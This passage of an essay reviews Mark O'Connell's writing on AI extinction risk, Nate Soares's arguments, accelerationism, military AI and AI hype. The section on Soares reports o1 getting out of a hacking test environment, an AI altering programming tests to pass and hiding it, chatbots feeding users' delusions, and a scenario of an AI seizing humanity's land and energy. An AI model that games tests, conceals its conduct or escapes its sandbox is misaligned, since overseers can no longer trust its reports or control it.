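The reviewers go further than O'Connell on funding. He told The Ringer that Thiel's money was "there, or thereabouts" in almost all the major technologies he looked into, but he was talking about the book's technologies in general, not AI safety. Read's one complaint was that the book didn't look at money often enough and mentioned Musk and Thiel only briefly. The explicit accusation comes from the historian of technology McCray (2017), who wrote in *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious* that celebrities' fears had created "a cottage industry" of think tanks, funded partly by technology companies and their executives. He suggested that a cynic might call it "a self-licking ice cream cone", meaning something that exists to keep itself going.

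The facts about the money are right. Thiel became a donor to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, between 2004 and 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names him and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the early field, which was closely tied to transhumanism. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* reports that Musk later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford each had about $1 million a year at that point, so Musk's gift would have funded both for five years.

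Who paid for the research doesn't affect whether a machine told to end cancer might do so by killing people, and anyone who can follow the argument can ignore the funding. But most people can't check the whole argument and have to decide whom to trust, so it is fair for them to ask where the money came from. O'Connell, who had no scientific training, was in that position. He began by thinking that if such clever people were worried, "shouldn't we all be worrying with them?" Their worry is a weak reason to believe in the risk, and the funding makes it weaker, because saying a product might end the world also makes it sound impressive.

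If the industry did fund MIRI as advertising, it spent its money badly, because MIRI now wants to stop the industry's main project. The Irish Times reports that Silicon Valley has put more than $200 million into political committees that target politicians who do not fully support the push for smarter AI. Musk, who once warned of AI's dangers, now builds it himself. Most of the money now backs continued AI development, so most of the financial motive for biased judgement is on that side too.

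### "We built ingenious devices"

O'Connell couldn't hold on to his suspicions for long. At times, he writes, he became convinced that he was the deluded one and Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right". The idea seemed to him "intuitively, poetically, mythologically right", if not quite plausible. "We built ingenious devices, and we destroyed things," he writes of our species. He told Gaffney that he had been imagining a machine that treated us as we had treated other primates, but added that people had done a lot of good things too.

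The story's mythological appeal is no better evidence for the risk than its likeness to religion is against it. But the remark makes a serious point. People have driven many species to extinction without hating them, usually because they wanted the land or weren't paying attention, so greater ability combined with indifference is enough to kill. This doesn't show that a machine would be indifferent, which Soares has spent the years since trying to establish.

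### What Soares argues now

Soares is now MIRI's president, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, a podcast interview from late 2025, he says that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. In another interview, Greenberg's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he complains that people mishear this as a claim that a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention because so much is at stake.

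The reasoning has changed as well. Russell assured O'Connell that the problem was people failing to say clearly what they wanted, not machines forming goals of their own. Soares now thinks the more pressing problem is that developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they have in mind, however clearly they state it. To make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, they set up a process that adjusts trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and then train it further to please users and solve problems. They understand the process but not the numbers it produces, and if the model threatens a reporter, there is no faulty line of code for them to correct.

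He expects this process to produce drives that are close to what the developers wanted, but not quite the same. He compares it to evolution, which "trained" our ancestors to survive and reproduce and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That worked well until people were clever enough to invent Oreos and birth control. In the same way, he argues, a small mismatch in a weak AI could become enormous in a powerful AI with more options. Such an AI would take the land and energy it needed, and people would die "just like ants dying under skyscrapers".

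Some of his evidence fits Russell's older argument better than this one. In a 2024 hacking test, OpenAI's model o1 had to steal secret files from several servers, but the testers had forgotten to start one of them. According to Soares, o1 got out of the test environment, started the server itself and made it output the file. The test shows a machine getting round an obstacle in a way nobody expected, but o1 was pursuing the goal its testers had set, so this isn't evidence of alien drives.

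Chatbots that encourage users' delusions are a better example. Soares points out that if you ask a chatbot whether to tell someone with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or to tell them they are the chosen one, it gives the sensible answer. In long conversations, some have done the opposite, even after their makers tried to stop it. This is also a reply to the objection that a clever machine would know what we meant, because the chatbot apparently did know. Soares admits that the training itself may be at fault, since it rewards answers users like. He also admits that the line between a badly chosen goal and a badly learned one is blurry.

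His argument about good behaviour is less convincing. He told Greenberg that helpful chatbots are no evidence either way, because an AI with good values and an AI with strange ones would both act helpfully in training. Yet he counts their lapses as evidence of strange drives. If lapses make his theory more likely, then fewer lapses must make it less likely, unless the machines are only getting better at hiding them. He can support that possibility with users' reports of an AI that cheated on programming tasks by altering the tests, apologised when caught, and then cheated again while concealing it. These reports are a reason not to take good behaviour at face value, but they fall far short of showing that everyone will die.

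The last step is also the hardest to check. Greenberg asked whether an AI might end up caring about people a little. Soares answered that humans cared a little about wolves and bred them into dogs, so an AI that cared a little about us might remake us into something it liked better. That is unsettling, but wolves still exist, so his analogy does not end in extinction.

### Two other outsiders

O'Connell's chapter doesn't go far into these questions because he spends it on the people and his own reactions. Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, covered the same world in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), but he wanted to find out whether the argument was right. The title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it could use for something else. Chivers goes through the reasoning one premise at a time, looks at what AI researchers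 think of it, and comes away thinking the danger is real enough to take seriously. He also writes about the people. Aaronson, in *Book Review*, quotes Chivers's account of how arguments about the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky, "blew up in spectacular style" on Aaronson's blog in 2014.

Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, shares O'Connell's view that Silicon Valley is selling salvation, but he also disputes the science. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that exponential trends always run into limits, that brains are not much like computers, and that intelligence isn't a single quantity a machine can keep increasing. This kind of criticism could defeat Russell's argument, because the machine he describes is harmless if nobody can build anything so capable.

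It also exposes Becker to being wrong in a way that O'Connell's portraits never are, and events have weakened his case. By late 2025, as Mounk pointed out, AI models could win gold medals at mathematics Olympiads. Becker also attacks some claims that Soares doesn't need. Soares told Greenberg that an AI rapidly improving itself was "not central at all" to his case, and he expects large language models on their own to reach a plateau. He worries that someone will then find the next method, and that nobody can predict how capable it will be.

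## His later writing on apocalypse and artificial intelligence

After *To Be a Machine*, O'Connell turned from AI to other ways civilisation might end. *Notes from an Apocalypse*, published in April 2020 in the first weeks of the pandemic, reports on people who expect a collapse and have already chosen where they will be when it happens.

The book starts with O'Connell's own anxiety. At home in Dublin, he watches a video of a starving polar bear on his phone while his son watches a cartoon beside him. He is still asking whether it was right to bring a child into such a world, and he has a second child before the book ends. He shares the dread of the people he visits and doesn't claim to be saner than they are. He can't stop reading about the ruin of the planet, and he flies a good deal to write about it.

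### Who expects to escape

Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, and later bought a former sheep farm by Lake Wanaka. O'Connell visited the farm and connects its purchase with *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), a book Thiel admires, which predicts that the internet will let a clever, rich minority move their money out of the reach of democratic governments. According to *Collective Property Private Control* in the London Review of Books, Thiel has also recommended cyberspace, outer space and floating settlements at sea as escape routes from "the unthinking demos". In 2022 the local council refused him permission to build a lodge on the farm.

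Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would fly to New Zealand with Thiel if a pandemic struck. O'Connell counts rampaging AI among the disasters the plan was meant for. If so, it was a poor plan, because an AI trying to take over all the planet's land and energy would also try to take over the land around Lake Wanaka in New Zealand.

In South Dakota, a property developer named Robert Vicino leases out 575 concrete bunkers that the US Army built in the 1940s to store munitions. O'Connell saw the place as the logical extreme of the gated community. He came to believe that many "preppers", people who stockpile food and weapons in case society collapses, rather want a collapse in which everyone else turns savage and a well-armed man gets to protect his family.

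O'Connell also attended a convention of the Mars Society, whose founder, Robert Zubrin, thinks Mars can be for humanity what the frontier was for America. Elon Musk wants a self-sustaining city there as a backup in case something destroys life on Earth. O'Connell thought these ideas repeated the old story of colonial settlement. He remained critical in an October 2024 column in The Irish Times, which described Musk as the focus of a "quasi-messianic cult" and predicted that Musk would die on Earth.

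O'Connell argues that all these plans exclude most people. Those who can afford to escape have often profited from the economy they expect to fail, while the poor suffer first when it does. In a 2026 Irish Times column, he described climate change as, for most of us, "a slow, banal deterioration in our quality of life", and added that we are the lucky ones. He thinks planning an escape is worse than despairing, because it means giving up on everyone left behind.

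This argument is convincing about the bunkers and the sheep farm, which protect only their owners. It is less fair to the Mars settlers, who would have harder lives than the people they left behind and would be going to preserve the species rather than to save themselves. It doesn't apply to the catastrophe Soares expects, because nobody could buy their way out of it. It applies better to what O'Connell fears from AI, a future in which the owners get rich and everyone else loses their job.

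### Killing now and extinction later

In April 2024, O'Connell returned to AI risk in a column for The Irish Times. While writing *To Be a Machine*, he had sometimes been convinced that Soares was right, but he now called the idea that machines might wipe out humanity "palpably absurd". He was angry that the "doomers" who believed it had nothing to say about the people AI was already helping to kill.

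The Israeli magazine +972 had just reported that the Israel Defence Forces (IDF) were using a system called Lavender to pick targets in Gaza. Lavender drew on mass surveillance of the territory's 2.3 million residents and scored each from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas's armed wing or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It identified some 37,000 potential targets. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each and contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval". In the first weeks of the war, according to the report, the army's rules allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior one. O'Connell includes a denial from the IDF, which says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that the army reviews targets before strikes.

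O'Connell multiplies 20 permitted civilian deaths per target by 37,000 targets and gets nearly three-quarters of a million people, about a third of Gaza's population. The toll would be that high only if every target died in a separate strike that killed as many civilians as the rules allowed, so the figure measures how permissive the rules were rather than how many people would die. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 33,000 deaths when the column appeared.

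None of this bears on whether a future machine could kill everyone. People can campaign against landmines and also worry about nuclear war. Those who fear an AI catastrophe have not ignored military AI either. Stuart Russell, for example, made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the Future of Life Institute in 2017 as part of a campaign against weapons that choose their own targets.

Lavender is also awkward for AI-risk researchers because it differs from Russell's cancer example, in which the machine does something nobody wanted. By +972's account, Lavender did much what its users wanted, and people decided how many civilians could die. A better method of giving machines the right goals would have saved nobody. O'Connell concludes that AI is a tool like any other, and that powerful people use it for their own ends. That describes Lavender well, but Soares disputes that it will still apply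 to a machine that can outwit its owners, and O'Connell doesn't argue the point. The officer's 20-second approvals ought to worry both O'Connell and Soares, since a person who approves whatever the machine suggests is no longer much of a check on it.

O'Connell kept writing about technology and war. In a July 2025 column for The Irish Times, he criticised the founder of Spotify and accused technology investors of "a collective embrace of the military-industrial complex". In September 2025 he wrote about Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, for The New York Review of Books. Palantir, which Thiel co-founded with CIA money, sells data software to armies and governments. In his book *The Technological Republic*, Karp criticises Silicon Valley as unadventurous. The London Review of Books called the book, in effect, a sales brochure.

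### "Applied statistics"

In June 2024 O'Connell wrote in The Irish Times that he very much liked his transcription software, which spared him hours of typing up interviews and had recently begun to summarise them. He noted, a little uneasily, that people used to be paid for this work. But he thought companies had wildly oversold the large language models behind the software. One user of Google's new AI search summaries had been advised to put glue in pizza sauce, apparently because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, and another to drink two litres of urine a day for kidney stones. He wrote that intelligence was "still drinking piss and eating glue", and agreed with the science fiction writer Ted Chiang that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI.

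The following March, in an Irish Times article titled *AI is already a focus of endless delusion, magical thinking*, he called chatbots "a kind of luxury search engine with a tendency to make things up".

That description hasn't lasted. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Put *n* points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. A straight row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Carefully scaled grids do somewhat better, and Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better. In his version, for any number ε above zero, however small, the count stays below

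*n*^(1 + ε)

once *n* is large enough. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof. No search engine, however luxurious, could have found it, because nobody had written it.

O'Connell had said that a language model can't tell useful results from useless ones. That was a reasonable complaint about Google's summaries in 2024, but a model that can't do this at all won't get through a long proof. He might fall back on Chiang's phrase. It still fairly describes how developers build these systems, by fitting an enormous number of values to data, but it turned out to be a bad guide to what the systems could do. O'Connell came close to admitting the difficulty in January 2025, when he wrote that he had "no idea what on earth is going on in there".

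The proof doesn't refute his doubts about machine consciousness. He had complained of "delusions about machines 'thinking' or becoming self-aware", and a correct proof isn't evidence that anything was aware of writing it. It also doesn't refute his belief that people are worth more than their ability to compute. But neither view makes AI safer, because Russell's machine has to find plans that work, and it can do that without feeling anything.

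### A new mythology

The March 2025 column is mainly about faith. O'Connell takes his theme from Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers who argued in 1944 that the Enlightenment had driven out superstition but become a myth itself. He sees the same pattern in talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at almost any mental task. Altman had said AGI was coming into view and imagined curing all diseases. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had told staff that working 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for winning the race to build it. O'Connell was amused by the idea of employees working overtime to make themselves obsolete.

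He predicted that superhuman AI would probably not arrive within a couple of years, but that people would start to talk as though it had. They were already treating chatbots as minds, which he called "algorithmic animism". This conflates the belief that chatbots have minds with the belief that AI will become superhuman, though a person can hold one without the other. Someone who thinks the chatbot Grok has opinions about Donald Trump may be fooling himself, but the expectation that AI will outdo scientists is a forecast that events can confirm or refute.

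O'Connell writes that if you show him a work made entirely by AI that is "absolutely insanely good", he'll show you someone who is "absolutely insanely easily impressed". It's a good joke, but it makes his view of AI art harder to refute, because anyone who disagrees with him no longer counts as a judge. He also accuses technologists of continually redefining intelligence to fit whatever machines can do. Sceptics have often changed the definition to exclude what machines can do. Once a computer could win at chess, for example, they decided that chess didn't need intelligence.

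### Writing and thinking

In a July 2025 column listed by The Irish Times, O'Connell compared using ChatGPT for an essay with using a forklift to lift weights. Chiang had made the same comparison in The New Yorker the year before. People lift weights to get stronger, so having a forklift do it defeats the purpose. Similarly, students write essays to learn to think, which nobody else can do for them.

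This is the best argument in the columns because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. Better AI wouldn't weaken it, just as a stronger forklift would be no more use in a gym. The argument doesn't cover writing that people need only for the result, such as an interview transcript, which O'Connell happily leaves to a machine. He also doesn't claim to be more virtuous than today's students. According to the headline of an October 2024 column, he "might not have been above using it" himself.

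By April 2026 he was worrying about readers as well as writers. The Irish Times' *Sheer prevalence of AI prose* (2026) describes what happened to *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard that was first a self-published success. Readers noticed signs of AI in the prose, someone posted a video about it lasting two hours and 40 minutes, and Orbit Books cancelled publication. Ballard blamed a freelance editor. O'Connell didn't think Ballard was the main villain and looked for deeper causes in publishing and the wider culture. He was more interested in how the amount of AI prose had made readers suspicious, which can harm writers who have never used the technology.

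### Water, power and work

In *There's nothing magical or airy about artificial intelligence* (January 2025), O'Connell described the resources AI uses up. "The Cloud", despite its weightless name, consists of buildings full of machines, many of them near Dublin. Data centres used 21 per cent of Ireland's electricity and were on course to use a third by the end of the decade, while employing only about 16,000 people. He called AI "a machine of exploitation and despoliation all the way down", which takes fuel from the ground and knowledge and labour from people, and sends the profits to its owners.

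The national figures make a strong case, particularly as Ireland still generates most of its electricity from fossil fuels. His claim that ChatGPT uses three litres of water for every 100 words is weaker. In 2024 the Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside had estimated about half a litre for a 100-word email. In 2025 Google said its data centres used 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops, for a typical Gemini text prompt. Google's figure leaves out the water that power stations use, but that can't explain such a large gap. The power grid is a better guide to whether AI harms the environment than the water used for a single answer.

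In the column where he warned that AI might transform or wipe out whole sectors of employment, O'Connell also wrote that its benefit to humanity "may turn out to be negligible". Both can be true if the owners keep all the gains, which seems to be what he expects.

### The accelerationists

O'Connell directs most of his anger at people who want AI to replace us. In his April 2025 Irish Times article *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI*, he repeated a story from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. At a lunch in Palo Alto, some young AI scientists had told Lanier that they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their child when they ought to be committed to the AI of the future. O'Connell had built much of his first book on being a father. The scientists apparently agreed with him about how strongly parenthood binds people,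 but took it as a reason not to have children.

He wrote that such ideas were niche, even eccentric, when he was reporting *To Be a Machine* in 2014 and 2015, but had since become common. He blamed effective accelerationism, the view that AI should be developed as fast as possible with little or no restraint. Some of its supporters expect abundance and cures for every disease. Others, in what he calls its "darker inflections", expect AI to overthrow us and are content with that. His evidence that the ideas have spread is anecdotal, based on one lunch and Lanier's impression of the people he meets, but Lanier is well placed to know.

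O'Connell traces the idea to Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s, later moved to Shanghai, and wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". Land is a forerunner of the movement, but a group of technologists, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, started it online in 2022 and gave it its name and cheerful tone.

The column's main evidence is a post by Musk: "It increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further function. O'Connell took the post as proof of contempt for humanity. But in August 2014 Musk had written that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and called it unfortunate that this was increasingly probable. The later post could therefore express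 resignation. Musk's decision to build AI himself is better evidence against him than the post is.

Others have expressed the view O'Connell attributed to Musk. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from it as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), said AI could displace humans and that "we should not resist succession".

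Page was objecting to people like Soares. In his April 2024 column, O'Connell treated doomers and accelerationists as two parties to the same silly debate, but they want opposite things, and he largely agrees with Soares about the accelerationists. Eliezer Yudkowsky even sounds like O'Connell when he says, in The Irish Times, that Musk and Altman are racing ahead so they can be "the God Emperor of the Earth". O'Connell and Soares disagree about what to fear. O'Connell fears what the owners will do with AI, whereas Soares thinks even the owners will lose control of it. Soares also says that sympathetic politicians keep quiet for fear of looking "a little too crazy", and a columnist who calls the danger absurd gives them more reason for that fear.

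O'Connell's tone has become harsher since 2017. He once flew to California to hear Soares out, and described his odd socks with some affection. In the 2025 column he guesses that Musk's reading consists of "cry-laughing emojis" posted by flatterers. A short weekly column doesn't allow him to spend a day with someone, and his targets are now much more powerful than they were. But he was fairest when he had to meet the people he thought were wrong, and the columns have lost that fairness.

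### The charge of hype

O'Connell returned to the subject of extinction in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026), a column published on 19 September 2026. According to its standfirst, apocalyptic ideas feed "a viciously recursive AI hype cycle" and serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital".

Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that more senior people had issued similar warnings at least four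 times since 2023, and attributes the spread of this one more to the political moment than to anything new in the argument.

A warning can help a company raise money whatever the person who gave it intended, so Coxon's sincerity doesn't refute O'Connell. But O'Connell himself wrote in March 2025 that Altman and Brin gained from the hype and also clearly believed it. If belief and self-interest can go together, pointing out the self-interest doesn't show that the belief is false. The charge also fits a chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful much better than it fits Soares. He thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, and he hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.
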